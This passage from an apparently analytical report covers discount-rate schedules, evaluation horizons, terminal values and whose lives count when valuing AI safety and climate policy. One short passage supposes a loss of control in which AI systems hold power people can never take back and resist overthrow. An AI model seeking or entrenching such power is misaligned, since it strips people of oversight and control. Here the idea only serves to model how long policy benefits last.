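In the second row, the possibility of an AI boom makes the rate fall steeply, but from a much higher starting point. A dollar in year 100 has half the weight it would have if ordinary growth were certain. Uncertainty about growth doesn't increase the weight of the distant future when the only alternative to ordinary growth is faster growth.

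The third row adds a 10% chance that consumption shrinks by 1% a year, in which case people a century from now would consume 37% of what they do today. This scenario accounts for about 90% of the weight in year 100. Analysts who expect AI to leave some chance of long decline, for example through mass displacement of workers or lasting conflict, can therefore defend a low rate for distant years. They also have to defend the probability they choose, since the result depends almost entirely on it.

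A boom also has to last to make rates fall in this way. If AI makes everyone ten times richer and growth then returns to 2%, the rate for later years returns to 3%. Being unsure whether that jump will happen roughly halves the weight on every later dollar, but it doesn't make the weight decline more slowly from then on.

All of these rates apply to money. If the value placed on a life rises with income, growth has much less effect on the discount rate for lives. A declining schedule therefore matters less for a safety measure that mainly saves lives than for one that protects property or output.

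### The Weitzman–Gollier puzzle

In 2004, Gollier pointed out that the same uncertainty can seem to support a rising rate. The analyst could carry today's cost forward instead of converting a future benefit to today's money. A dollar invested for 100 years grows to $2.72 at 1% and to $1,097 at 7%. The average is about $550, equivalent to a steady return of 6.3%. Over longer periods this rate approaches 7%, the highest of the possible rates, while Weitzman's approaches the lowest.

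The same project can look worthwhile under one method and not under the other. Suppose a project costs $10 now and pays $100 in a century. The $100 has an expected present value of $18, so the project has an expected gain of about $8. Measured in year-100 money, it has an expected loss of nearly $5,400, because the $10 would have grown to $5,500 on average if invested instead.

Gollier and Weitzman resolved the puzzle together in 2010. Their reply is that a dollar is not worth the same in the two futures. Under the Ramsey rule, a 7% rate goes with a world that becomes much richer, where an extra dollar adds little to anyone's welfare. The $1,097 in that world brings no more welfare than $2.72 does in the slow-growing one. Once the analyst converts both sums to welfare before averaging, carrying costs forward gives the same verdict as bringing benefits back, and the rate declines towards the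 lowest possibility. (The match with Weitzman's original formula is exact only if today's consumption is the same whichever rate is right. Otherwise the analyst has to adjust the two probabilities, which changes how quickly the rate declines.)

The reply works when people are uncertain about a fact, such as future growth. But much of the disagreement between Stern and Nordhaus was about values, and no later observation will show whose view of time preference was correct, so averaging their weights is closer to a compromise between moral views than to a forecast. A government may have good reasons to compromise, but those reasons don't follow from Weitzman's mathematics.

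### Plans that change as time passes

Another objection is that a government with a declining schedule may later reject its own plans. For example, the schedule that the UK published in February 2026 used 3.5% for the first 30 years and 3.0% for years 31 to 75. Consider a plan to spend £100 million in year 40 for a benefit in year 50. Viewed from today, both dates fall in the 3.0% period, so the benefit has to be at least £134 million. If officials apply the schedule afresh in year 40, the rate for the next ten years is 3.5%, and the benefit has to be at least £141 million. A project that returns £138 million would therefore pass today but fail in year 40.

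If the discount rate declines because its true value is uncertain, a change of plan may reflect what people have learned. In Weitzman's example, the true rate is either 1% or 7% throughout. Someone who discovers after 40 years that it is 7% has good reason to cancel projects that had looked worthwhile, and someone who discovers that it is 1% has reason to add more.

That defence fails if officials learn nothing and restart the schedule. One solution is to tie the rates to calendar years, so that a rate chosen for the 2060s still applies in that decade unless new evidence justifies changing it. Regular reviews also help, and Freeman and Groom recommend one at least every five years, or sooner if growth forecasts change substantially.

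AI could resolve much of the uncertainty about growth within one or two of those reviews. A plan to fund safety research for 30 years may therefore need revising, but that wouldn't be evidence that the original plan was wrong. However, a plan that only works if later governments keep paying is risky under any schedule, and the analyst should account for the chance that they stop.

### From 3.5% to 3% in the UK

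The UK adopted declining rates in 2003 in the Green Book, its manual for judging public spending and regulation, and many other governments followed. HM Treasury's February 2026 guidance set a rate of 2.5% for years 76 to 125, after the 3.5% and 3.0% steps. HM Treasury says that since 2018, present values have covered only the first 125 years.

These are forward rates, meaning each applies only to its own range of years. To weight a benefit in year 60, the analyst discounts it at 3.0% back to year 30 and then at 3.5% to the present.

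Freeman and Groom reviewed this schedule and recommended two replacements in June 2026. Most projects would use the standard one. The other is for "social insurance", meaning measures against severe risks to society as a whole whose benefits are largest when the economy is in deep trouble.

| | UK schedule, February 2026 | Review, standard | Review, social insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years 0–30 | 3.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |
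| Years 31–75 | 3.0% | 2.5% | 1.0% |
| Years 76–125 | 2.5% | 2.25% | 0.75% |
| Weight in year 20 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Weight in year 60 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| Weight in year 125 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.28 |
| Present value of £1 a year for 125 years | £30 | £35 | £64 |

The standard 3% consists of 2% for a benefit that is certain to arrive and a 1% premium for risk. The 2% comes partly from the Ramsey rule, which gives 2.375% with time preference of 0.5%, an elasticity of 1.25 and growth of 1.5%. Freeman and Groom subtract half a percentage point because the possibility of a rare economic disaster makes safe future income more valuable. They round the result, 1.875%, up to 2% after comparing it with other evidence, including inflation-protected UK government bonds, which then yielded slightly over 2%.

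The 1% premium is there because most public projects pay off best when people are already well off. A new railway, for example, carries more passengers in a boom. The premium replaces the old formula's allowance for catastrophic risk, which was also 1%.

Parashuraman reported for Reuters on 4 September that the government would cut the headline discount rate from 3.5% to 3% and respond to the rest of the review at the Budget on 28 October. The response was published that day, according to EconoTimes' *HM Treasury Adds Green Book Discount Rate Review Response* (2026). The web page for HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2013) lists an update on the same date "to reflect changes to the approach to discounting". University of York (2026) reported in November that ministers had accepted 15 of the 23 recommendations in full and five in part. Ministers also committed to reviewing the rate every five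 years.

The 3% headline rate is therefore official policy. The 1.5% social-insurance rate was a separate recommendation, and the Treasury did not commit to it by accepting the headline rate. Analysts should treat the 1.5% rate as a proposal unless the October edition of the Green Book confirms it.

### Why insurance deserves a lower rate

For social insurance, Freeman and Groom would replace the usual premium of 1% with one of −0.5%, because a pound is worth more to a society that has just become poorer. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a disaster that halves everyone's consumption. With an elasticity of 1.25, an extra pound would do about 2.4 times as much good after the disaster as without it. One programme pays £1,000 only if the disaster happens, and another pays £50 regardless. Both have an expected payoff of £50, but the first produces about 2.2 times as much expected welfare.

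A lower discount rate is a crude way to capture the extra value of insurance, because its effect builds up with time. Using 1.5% instead of 3% raises the weight on a benefit by 8% if it arrives in five years, 55% in 30 years, and more than sixfold in 125 years. In the example, the extra value of insurance doesn't depend on how long the benefit takes to arrive. An analyst who relies on the social-insurance rate will therefore miss most of that value when assessing protection against an AI disaster that might happen within a few years.

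Freeman and Groom note that analysts can instead adjust the expected benefits for risk before discounting. That is the better method for near-term AI risks. In this example, it would more than double the benefit, whether the disaster was two years away or 20. After that, the analyst should discount at the risk-free 2%, because using 1.5% would count the insurance value twice.

### Would AI safety measures qualify?

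Some AI risk policies appear to qualify for the exception. The review's examples are pandemic preparedness and measures against the largest terrorist attacks, and it also mentions protection in times of war. Work to stop people using AI to make a pathogen or shut down a power grid has much the same purpose. Under the review, though, departments would have to persuade the Treasury in each case, and the benefits must be strongly counter-cyclical, meaning that they arrive mainly when the economy is doing badly.

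This condition is harder to meet for AI than for pandemics, because the systems that could cause a disaster may also be making people much richer. Suppose there is a 50% chance of ordinary growth of 2% for ten years, a 45% chance of an AI boom with 10% growth, and a 5% chance of the same boom followed by an AI disaster. If the disaster halves consumption, people will be about 36% richer than today and slightly richer than they would have been without the boom. A pound paid in the disaster is then worth 1.2 times as much as a pound paid whatever happens, compared with 2.2 times in the earlier example.

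If the disaster removes only a quarter of consumption, the pound is worth about 0.8 times as much. A measure that helped only in that case would have the risk profile of an ordinary project and should carry a positive risk premium. To qualify as social insurance, an AI safety measure would need to address disasters severe enough to leave people poorer than in most of the other futures the analyst considers plausible, or protect people who haven't benefited from the boom.

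Spending on defences against AI-enabled pandemics or attacks on infrastructure has the strongest case for a lower discount rate, because such attacks could cause a deep recession and don't require an economic boom to happen. The case is much weaker for a reporting rule that mainly catches everyday failures. The rule would prevent the most harm when companies use AI most heavily, which is likely to be when the economy is strong, so the standard rate suits it better.

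The argument for social insurance doesn't apply to extinction, because it depends on survivors having a greater need for money, and extinction leaves no survivors. Preventing extinction is still valuable because people would go on living, and the analyst has to value those lives directly.

### Where the schedule runs out

The 125-year limit matters much more under the social-insurance schedule. If a constant benefit lasted forever and each schedule's last rate continued, the years after year 125 would account for about 4% of the benefit's discounted value at the February 2026 rates, 5% at the review's standard rates, and 37% at the social-insurance rates.

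For measures that save lives, the total may never level off as the horizon lengthens. Freeman and Groom recommend abolishing the UK's separate 1.5% discount rate for health. Analysts would instead convert health benefits to money, let their value rise over time and discount them like any other benefit. The review suggests that a rise of about 2% a year could be an acceptable default. With the standard discount rate at 3%, the net rate for lives would then be about 1%.

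Combining that default with the social-insurance rate gives a net rate of about −0.5%, so preventing a death in 30 years would count for 16% more than preventing one now. After year 30 the net rate drops to about −1%. Each extra year therefore adds more to the total than the year before, and only the cut-off keeps the total finite. If we used the review's growth forecast of 1.5% instead, the net rate would be zero for the first 30 years but still negative after that.

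Beyond 125 years, Freeman and Groom recommend replacing the ready-made schedule with explicit welfare analysis, because small errors in the rate compound. An error of half a percentage point changes the weight by a factor of 1.9 after 125 years and 4.5 after 300. In a welfare analysis, the analyst describes how people would live with and without the policy in each plausible future, estimates their welfare directly, and compares the results. The analyst still has to choose a rate of pure time preference and assign probabilities, but these choices are explicit instead of hidden in a single discount rate.

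The review recommends the same approach for transformational projects of any length, partly because they may change the economy's growth rate. A long delay to advanced AI could do this, which would alter the growth forecast used to set the discount rate. No single discount schedule could then apply both with and without the delay. A small audit rule would leave growth almost unchanged, so an official could reasonably appraise it with a 3% discount rate.

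## Choosing the last year to count

The UK's 125-year limit is one of several endpoints used for policies with very long-term effects. Climate economists have ended their analyses in 2100, 2200 and 2300, partly because of how long the damage lasts and how far the available projections run.

### Where climate models stop

Carbon dioxide leaves the atmosphere slowly. Peres (2024), in *Social Discounting and the Tragedy of the Horizon*, puts the rate at 0.25% to 0.5% a year, so at least 78% of today's emissions will still be there in 50 years. Rennert, Prest and colleagues, in *The Social Cost of Carbon*, therefore want estimates to cover 200 to 300 years of damage, but found that nearly all projections of population, income and emissions end in 2100.

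Modellers have often filled the gap with simple assumptions. US officials who set the carbon estimates in 2010 extended their scenarios from 2100 to 2300. EPA reports that they assumed population growth would fall in a straight line to zero by 2200, and growth in income per person would do the same by 2300. *Advancing the estimation of future climate impacts within the United States* describes how modellers similarly used straight lines to extend the damage curves of a US model from 2090 to 2300.

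For its 2023 estimates, the EPA kept the 2300 endpoint but used projections designed to run that far. These projections combine statistical models with the judgement of experts, including ten economists who gave ranges for growth in 2050, 2100, 2200 and 2300. The economists' views have no weight before 2030 and full weight from 2200, so the growth figures from 2200 to 2300 are expert opinion, but the researchers first tested the experts on questions with known answers.

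The *Stern Review* ran its model to 2200 and assumed that after that, climate change would keep destroying the same share of output each year forever.

### How much damage falls after the cut-off

Under official US guidance from 2003, the endpoint should be late enough to include "all the significant benefits and costs likely to result from the rule". In the National Academies' *Valuing Climate Damages* (2017), an expert panel proposed more specifically that the horizon should capture the "vast majority" of the present value of damages, which it defined as much more than 50% but less than 100%.

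No single year passes this test at every discount rate, because the necessary horizon depends on how fast damages grow and how fast discounting shrinks them. EPA says only that stopping at 2300 captures "the majority" of discounted damages, which is a weaker claim than the panel's test requires. It also finds that the discounted yearly damage from a tonne of emissions peaks by 2100 and then declines steadily, so a model that stopped in 2100 would leave out that entire decline.

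Critics of carbon regulation have measured how much the endpoint matters. Kevin Dayaratna, a statistician at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, reran Nordhaus's climate model with an endpoint of 2150 instead of 2300. Dayaratna, in *At What Cost?*, gave Congress the results in 2017. For a tonne emitted in 2020 they were:

| Discount rate | Damage to 2300 | Damage to 2150 | Share after 2150 |
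|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | $56.92 | $44.41 | 22% |
| 3% | $37.79 | $32.38 | 14% |
| 5% | $12.10 | $11.85 | 2% |
| 7% | $5.87 | $5.85 | 0.3% |

At a discount rate of 5% or 7%, the last 150 years contribute almost nothing to the estimate, so doubts about forecasting them are no reason to reject it. Dayaratna, however, treats the drop as evidence that the estimates are too fragile to use.

Ending the count in a fixed calendar year also leaves out more of the damage from later emissions. If the count ends in 2150, a tonne emitted in 2020 has 130 years to do harm, while a tonne emitted in 2050 has 100. The Institute for Energy Research, which opposes carbon regulation, reports that 28% of the damage from a tonne emitted in 2050 falls after 2150, at a 2.5% discount rate.

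At Stern's discount rate, the endpoint matters far more. In 2007 Nordhaus said that more than half of Stern's estimated damages fell after 2800. *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change* (Nordhaus 2006), an earlier version of the same critique, contains figures that can be used to check this. In one of Stern's more severe scenarios, climate change costs less than 1% of world output in 2050, 2.9% in 2100 and 13.8% in 2200.

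In the next table, the loss follows straight lines between those points, using 1% for 2050, and stays at 13.8% from 2200 onwards. Output grows at 1.3% a year throughout.

| Discount rate | Share after 2100 | Share after 2200 | Share after 2800 | Total damage, in years of 2006 output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4% (Stern) | 99% | 93% | 51% | 122 |
| 3% | 69% | 22% | almost 0 | 1.4 |
| 5.5% (Nordhaus) | 17% | 0.6% | almost 0 | 0.15 |

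Nordhaus's remark is barely correct for this scenario. Damage that stays at a fixed share of output grows as fast as the economy, which cancels 1.3 points of Stern's 1.4% discount rate. At the remaining 0.1%, a loss in 2800 still counts 55% as much as the same proportional loss in 2200.

The table also shows that the discount rate matters more when the count runs longer. Lowering the rate from 5.5% to 1.4% makes the total about 9 times as large if the count stops in 2100, and about 800 times as large if it never stops. Most of the effect of a very low discount rate therefore comes from years after 2100.

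Counting distant years with little discounting can lead to strange conclusions. Nordhaus imagined that scientists discover a "wrinkle" in the climate that will cost 0.1% of consumption every year from 2200. Under the Stern Review's discounting assumptions, it would be worth giving up 56% of one year's world consumption today to prevent this loss.

### Reasons to stop early

The most common argument for an early endpoint is that nobody can forecast the distant future. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Comments OMB Technical Support Document Social Cost of Carbon* (2021) called 2300 "well beyond the limits of informed speculation" and asked for a limit of 2150. In *Loaded DICE* (2013), Dayaratna and Kreutzer thought even 2150 was too distant for meaningful policy.

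However, ending the count in 2150 amounts to forecasting exactly zero damage from 2151 onwards, which is too precise a forecast for someone who believes that the 22nd century is unpredictable. It would be more consistent to widen the range of possible outcomes, as *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* (Rennert, Errickson and colleagues, 2022) does. Its 90% range for world population in 2300 runs from 2.8 billion to 21 billion, and its range for average growth implies that people in 2300 could be anywhere from 1.6 to about 1,700 times as rich as in 2020. Even with this much uncertainty, it estimates the damage from a tonne of CO2 at $44 to $413, with an average of $185.

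Unpredictability is a better reason to ignore a policy's distant effects when the analyst can't tell whether those effects will be good or bad. A change in parking rules might make the world of 2200 slightly better or slightly worse, so zero is a fair estimate of its expected effect. An extra tonne of carbon dioxide, by contrast, will almost certainly make the world warmer in 2200. The analyst therefore has to justify ignoring distant effects for each policy separately, whereas a cut-off ignores them for every policy.

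An early endpoint can even reverse the conclusion. The Institute for Energy Research notes that in FUND, another climate model that US officials used, warming brings net benefits for the first few decades and net damage later. An analyst who stopped early enough would count emissions as a benefit.

Another argument is that the effects of most policies fade. Laws lapse, buildings wear out, and other people would eventually have made the same discovery. This justifies a weight that declines gradually. If something has a chance *f* each year of wiping out the policy's effect, the expected effect in year *t* is e^(−ft) of its original size. With *f* at 2%, a benefit that would otherwise be constant adds up to 50 years' worth before discounting. A cut-off at year 50 gives the same total, but it assumes that the effect is certain to last until year 50 and then vanish.

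When the fading rate is uncertain, the analyst should average the weights that the possible rates imply, as Weitzman did for uncertain discount rates. Suppose a benefit is equally likely to fade at 10% or at 0.1% a year. Before discounting, it is worth 505 years of benefit on average, almost all from the slow-fading case. Using the average fading rate of about 5% would give only 20 years.

Later generations can also correct mistakes, and an analyst can include those corrections and their costs in the forecast instead of treating them as a reason to plan less for those generations. The experts behind EPA's emissions projections allowed for future climate policy in this way. But it is easy to be too optimistic about such corrections. EPA's coastal estimates assume that people foresee sea-level rise perfectly and always choose the cheapest protection, while studies of actual behaviour find that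 people invest much less in protection than such models predict.

Finally, governments budget for a few years at a time. In 2015 Mark Carney, then governor of the Bank of England, called the result the "tragedy of the horizon", because the costs of climate change fall mostly after today's decision-makers have left office. Peres links the same problem to high discount rates. A budget cycle is a good reason to divide a programme into stages and review each one, but the effects of the spending can continue after the budget ends.

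### Replacing the cut-off with a terminal value

An analyst who can't model the distant future year by year can add a terminal value, which is one sum that stands for everything after the modelled period. Company valuations commonly include one. Suppose that a policy's yearly benefit is *b* when the model ends in year *H*. If the benefit then grows at rate *g* and fades at rate *f*, and the discount rate is *r*, the terminal value in year *H* is

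b/(r + f − g).

Multiplying this by e^(−rH) gives its present value.

The programme discussed earlier costs $20 billion and yields $1 billion a year. At a 3% discount rate, the first 30 years of benefits are worth $19.8 billion, so an analyst who stops there would reject it. If the benefits continue forever, the terminal value adds $13.6 billion. If they fade at 10% a year after year 30, it still adds $3.1 billion, and the programme passes easily. In this case, the analyst doesn't need to know much about the distant future to see that stopping at year 30 gives the wrong answer.

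The method is less reliable when *r + f − g* is close to zero, because a small change in any of the three rates then changes the total greatly. Stern's treatment of the years after 2200 amounted to a terminal value with a net rate of 0.1%, and it accounted for 93% of the damage in the scenario above. If the loss had faded by 1% a year after 2200, total damage would have been worth about 19 years of output instead of 122.

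An analyst should therefore report the terminal value separately, along with the fading rate used to calculate it, so that readers who distrust the later years can see whether the policy looks worthwhile without them. The National Academies similarly recommended publishing how much of the estimated social cost of carbon arises over different time horizons.

### Which effects of AI policy last

AI forecasts become unreliable much sooner than climate forecasts. Forecasters disagree by about two decades on when AGI will arrive. Nobody can say with confidence which AI systems, companies or laws will exist in 2040, so an estimate of how many incidents a reporting rule will prevent that year is little more than a guess.

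Extinction is different because its main consequence is easy to predict. If humanity dies out in 2030, there will be no people in 2040 or 2140. A forecaster can be sure of that without knowing anything about the technology of 2140, although how much value would be lost remains uncertain.

A loss of control, in which AI systems hold power that people can never take back, might last almost as long as extinction, but this is harder to establish. Past regimes ended because rulers died, subjects rebelled or rivals invaded. AI systems don't age and could be very hard to overthrow, but they might still fail or fight among themselves. The analyst should therefore give loss of control a higher fading rate than extinction.

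The next table gives an example of how the evaluation horizon affects each kind of benefit. The discount rate is 3% for the first two rows and 1.5% for the third, which mainly concerns lives. The fading rates are illustrative.

| Benefit | Fading rate | Share within 10 years | Within 30 years | Within 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing faults in current AI systems | 20% | 90% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
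| Building a capable regulator | 5% | 55% | 91% | nearly 100% |
| Preventing extinction | 0.1% | 15% | 38% | 80% |

A ten-year horizon is reasonable for a rule that corrects faults in systems that companies will soon replace. For a policy against extinction, the same horizon omits 85% of the benefit. A single endpoint for all of a policy's effects is likely to be wrong for at least one of them. A better approach is to model temporary effects until they end and give lasting ones a terminal value.

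AI policies also face serious uncertainty about whether they help or harm. Safety research might make AI systems more useful and so speed up their deployment. A delay in one country might give the lead to less careful developers elsewhere. Extinction is permanent, so any change in its probability matters for a long time, but that permanence is no evidence that a particular policy lowers the probability.

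### Tarsney's test of persistence

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023), the philosopher Christian Tarsney uses a model to test whether the far future is too unpredictable to justify trying to influence it. The model compares two ways to spend $1 million. One is a reliable health programme that produces about 10,000 years of healthy life. The other slightly raises the probability that civilisation survives the next thousand years.

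The outcome depends mainly on three quantities:

- The first is the change in the probability of survival, *p*. Tarsney assumes that if humanity devoted all its effort to survival for a thousand years, it could raise the probability by at least one percentage point. A proportional share for $1 million is about 2 × 10^(−14), or 2 in 100 trillion.
- The second is *v*, the value of civilisation per year. It stays constant if people remain on Earth and grows if they settle other star systems.
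- The third is *r*, here the yearly chance of an event that cancels the difference the money made. For example, a later disaster could destroy the civilisation that the money had saved.

If civilisation stays on Earth, the expected benefit is roughly *pv/r*. With about 8 billion people alive, *pv* is 0.00016 years of life for each year the effect lasts, so the effect would have to last around 60 million years on average to match the health programme. Tarsney's own threshold is similar, requiring *r* to be below roughly 1 in 80 million. This is very demanding, since a typical mammal species survives only about a million years.

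If civilisation spreads through space at a tenth of the speed of light, the number of stars it reaches grows with the cube of time. The survival spending is then the better choice as long as *r* is below about 1 in 7,400 a year. Tarsney points out that when *r* is uncertain, the average depends mostly on the lowest values of *r*, for the same reason that the lowest discount rate dominates in Weitzman's argument. Even a small chance of both space settlement and a very low *r* can therefore be enough to favour the survival spending.

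Tarsney concludes that the case for influencing the far future is strong for someone who simply maximises expected value. But on some plausible views of the world, the case depends on tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs, and many people think it is unreasonable to base decisions on such probabilities. The case also requires a rate of pure time preference very close to zero. Even Stern's rate of 0.1% a year would limit the value of a constant benefit to 1,000 years' worth, however long it lasts, which is far short of 60 million.

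AI policy may not need such an extreme argument, because *p* could be much larger. Shulman and Thornley's package would cut the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points for up to $400 billion. If the catastrophe would be extinction, *p* is 2.5 × 10^(−9) for each $1 million, which is 125,000 times Tarsney's figure. With 8 billion people, each $1 million then saves an expected 20 years of life for every year that the effect lasts. At that rate, the package matches the health programme after 500 years instead of 60 million.

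A government's usual standard is much easier to meet. If the life of a person with 40 years left is valued at $11.8 million, a year of life is worth about $300,000, so $1 million has to save between three and four years of life. Counting only the 330 million Americans and ignoring discounting, the package would meet that standard if its effect lasted about four years. If the package were a thousand times less effective, its effect would have to last about 4,000 years, and nearly all the beneficiaries would be people not yet born.

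## Deciding whose lives count

An analyst who counts only people alive today has little reason to use a 4,000-year horizon, because nearly all of those people will be dead within 80 or 90 years. This limit comes from a moral view about whose welfare matters, not from forecasting or discounting, but readers of the finished analysis may see only a cut-off date.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) puts people's average remaining life at about 40 years, based on a world life expectancy of 73 and a median age of a little over 30. The next table assumes that the number of today's people still alive falls in a straight line to zero over 80 years, which gives the same average. It shows how much life would be lost if extinction happened this year, where one unit is a year of life for the whole present population. The last column assumes that births keep the population at its present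 size forever.

| Discount rate | Loss if only existing people count | Loss if everyone counts |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 21 years | 33 years |
| 1% | 31 years | 100 years |
| 0.1% | 39 years | 1,000 years |
| 0% | 40 years | no limit |

If only existing people count, lowering the discount rate from 1% to zero raises the loss by less than a third. The dispute over pure time preference therefore matters much less to someone who leaves out future generations.

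Readers can also easily mistake a moral view for a technical choice. An analyst who counts everyone without discounting, but stops after 40 years, gets the same total as one who counts only existing people and never stops. A reader who sees only the total can't tell whether the analyst was being cautious about forecasts or believed that people not yet born shouldn't count.

### From present citizens to everyone who might live

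Ordinary government practice comes closest to counting only a country's present citizens. The value of a statistical life reflects what Americans pay for their own safety, and Shulman and Thornley's main calculation counts only Americans, about 4% of the world's population. The best argument for this practice is that governments are accountable to the citizens whose money they spend. When governments judge policies by what citizens are willing to pay, they rarely ask citizens to give up much more than a policy is worth to them.

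Governments are inconsistent about whose lives they count. US carbon estimates cover damage to people who will live in 2300, and the Biden administration included damage outside the United States. Counting only one country's people can also make a worthwhile joint project look like a bad one. Shulman and Thornley describe a measure that costs $1 trillion and cuts the risk of global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. On their conservative figures, it is too expensive for the United States alone but would be worthwhile for a group of countries that shared the cost.

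The person-affecting view extends the count to all existing people, wherever they live, and to anyone who will exist whatever we choose. It starts from the idea that a bad act must be "bad for" someone, as Derek Parfit puts it in a passage quoted in *The Nonidentity Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If someone is never born, nobody exists to miss out. On this view extinction would be terrible because it would kill 8 billion people, but the absence of later generations would not make it worse. Bostrom adopts this perspective to ask when to build superintelligence and leaves the impersonal perspective for later work.

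Many people care about more than this. They want their grandchildren to have good lives and humanity to continue, but they don't give a stranger in the year 3000 the same weight as a neighbour. Beckerman and Hepburn's Humean tradition, in which concern fades as generations become more remote, is one version of this position. Jones allows for the position by adding one future generation in a variant of his model. The best argument for it is that it takes people's values as they are, but those values are not very stable. In a survey that Shulman and Thornley cite, 23% of people judged extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50% when people were prompted to consider long-term consequences, and to 77% when they were asked to suppose that future life would be much better than life today.

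The impersonal view counts everyone who might ever live. Longtermists combine it with the claim that we can influence the far future. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) argues that effects on the far future, which they take to begin about a century from now, are the most important feature of our actions today. Its moral premise is that what happens to people matters equally whenever it happens. The rest of the argument depends on numbers. If humanity stays on Earth and lasts a million years, with 10 billion lives per century, 100 trillion people are still to come, or 12,500 for each person now alive. Greaves and MacAskill treat this as a very cautious figure. Their main estimate is 10^24, because even a small chance of space settlement or conscious digital minds enormously raises the expected number of future lives.

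These estimates can be disputed. Birth rates tend to fall as countries get richer, and humanity may face so many other dangers that surviving one of them adds little to its expected lifespan. Wilkinson notes in *How to neglect the long term* that the philosopher David Thorstad doubts that the Earth's remaining billion habitable years imply a very large expected population, although Wilkinson finds a published reply persuasive. But pessimism has to be extreme to change the conclusion, because even a 50% chance that there will be no future people only halves the expected number.

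These numbers also create a difficulty for partial concern. If each future person counts a thousandth as much as a living one, 100 trillion of them still count as much as 100 billion living people, about 12 times the present population. Partial concern remains a middle position only if the weight keeps falling for later generations. Suppose the population stays at 8 billion and people live for 80 years, so that about 3 billion are born every 30 years. If people in the first 30-year generation count half as much as living people, and those in each later generation count half as much as those in the one before, all future generations together count as much as 3 billion living people. Mathematically, this is close to discounting later generations' welfare at 2.3% a year, so anyone who holds this position must defend a form of pure time preference.

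### Policies that change who is born

A carbon tax or a delay to AI changes where people work, whom they meet and when they have children, and a child conceived a month later is a different child. After enough generations, hardly anyone alive would have existed without the policy. This is the non-identity problem, which Parfit (1982) used in *Future generations* to challenge ordinary thinking about long-term policy.

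Suppose a country burns all its coal, and people in 2200 are poorer as a result but still have lives worth living. None of them can complain that the policy made them worse off, because without it they would never have existed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, for the same reason, a responsible environmental policy probably makes no particular future person better off. It brings a different, better-off group of people into existence.

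On a strict person-affecting view, the harm in 2200 is no reason to leave the coal in the ground. Greaves and MacAskill reject any position that leads to this result, because almost all the expected damage from climate change will fall on people not yet born. An official who uses the standard carbon estimates also rejects such positions, perhaps without realizing it.

A wider version of the person-affecting view matches each person in one possible future with a counterpart in the other and compares how well off they are, even if they are different people. Parfit (2017), in *Future people, the non-identity problem, and person-affecting principles*, also looked for a wider principle that could explain why a choice can be wrong even if it is worse for nobody. Under the matching approach, the people of 2200 count. People who might live under a permanent AI-run dictatorship also count, because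 a large population would exist either way and the policy affects how well it lives. Extinction leaves nobody to match, so it is still bad only because of what existing people lose.

Someone who holds the wider version may evaluate extinction over one lifetime but a permanent loss of control over thousands of years. Greaves and MacAskill use the same point to argue that the case for AI safety work doesn't depend on the impersonal view.

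Parfit concluded that the correct theory would not be person-affecting. But impersonal theories also have problems, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. If only total welfare matters, a trillion people whose lives are barely worth living can be a better outcome than 8 billion very happy ones. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion. Philosophers have not found a theory that avoids both this conclusion and the problem with person-affecting theories without creating other problems, so analysts have good reason to show results under more than one view.

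### Fixed and variable populations

Climate analysts mostly avoid these questions by taking population as given. To estimate the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide, they run a model with and without it, using the same population projection both times. The extra tonne might change which people are alive in 2200, but the model includes only their number and their losses, so analysts don't have to decide whether identity matters. They count even deaths from heat as a monetary cost and leave the projected population unchanged.

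This is a reasonable simplification, because one tonne hardly affects how many people will ever live. It also avoids most of the moral disagreement, since under nearly all theories it is good to raise the welfare of a future population whose size is roughly fixed.

When one model run ends in extinction and another has billions of people alive in 2200, the analyst has to decide how much to value the lives that extinction would prevent. An analyst who takes a person-affecting view leaves those lives out of the calculation, which gives them a value of zero. Under an impersonal view, the analyst counts them at full value and must also judge that future lives will be good on average.

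The same choice affects how extinction compares with smaller disasters. If only existing people count, a disaster that kills 10% of them is a tenth as bad as extinction. If everyone counts, the comparison depends on whether the population recovers. Alexandrie and Eden (2025), who summarize their work in the online collection *Summary thread*, show that preventing extinction does more long-run good for each present life saved only if the population would at least partly recover from the smaller disaster. If it never recovered, a tenth of all future lives would be lost as well.

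Alexandrie and Eden found less support than one might expect for the view that the population would recover after a disaster. They looked at three models of how birth rates respond. If the disaster kills people but leaves buildings and machines intact, only the Malthusian model, in which population grows until resources run short, clearly predicts a recovery. If it destroys people, capital and natural resources in equal proportion, none does. Analysts who treat extinction as a special case should therefore state how they assume the population would change after a lesser catastrophe.

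Whose lives count can change which risks come first. Shulman and Thornley cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates that a full-scale nuclear war has a 5% chance of happening this century, but only a 0.1% chance of permanently destroying humanity's prospects. They expect a government guided by longtermism would probably move money from nuclear risk towards AI and pandemics.

### The overshoot argument

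Greaves and MacAskill estimate, on assumptions they call highly conservative, that $1 billion of well-chosen spending on AI safety would lower the chance of existential catastrophe by at least 0.001 percentage points. If there are 100 trillion future people, that spending saves a billion lives in expectation, at $1 each. For comparison, they estimate that charities distributing malaria bednets save a life for about $4,000.

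If a government used these figures and was willing to pay as much per life as the bednet charities do, cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points would be worth $400 trillion, about four times what the world produces in a year. At the official US figure of $11.8 million per life, the sum would be nearly 3,000 times larger. Shulman and Thornley warn longtermists against combining their own population figures with official thresholds in this way, because most citizens would find the resulting budgets unacceptable.

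"How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?" argues that the longtermist argument demands too much. The argument is meant to show that governments should do more to prevent catastrophes, but if the loss of future generations is overwhelmingly bad, it also justifies extreme sacrifices by people now alive for minuscule reductions in risk. A government might pay researchers large salaries to stay away from slightly risky technologies, or build underground colonies whose residents never leave, and fund this by raising taxes and cutting pensions, medical care, parks and the arts. Voters would soon remove any government that tried this, so the paper concludes that a democracy can't use the longtermist argument as its guide.

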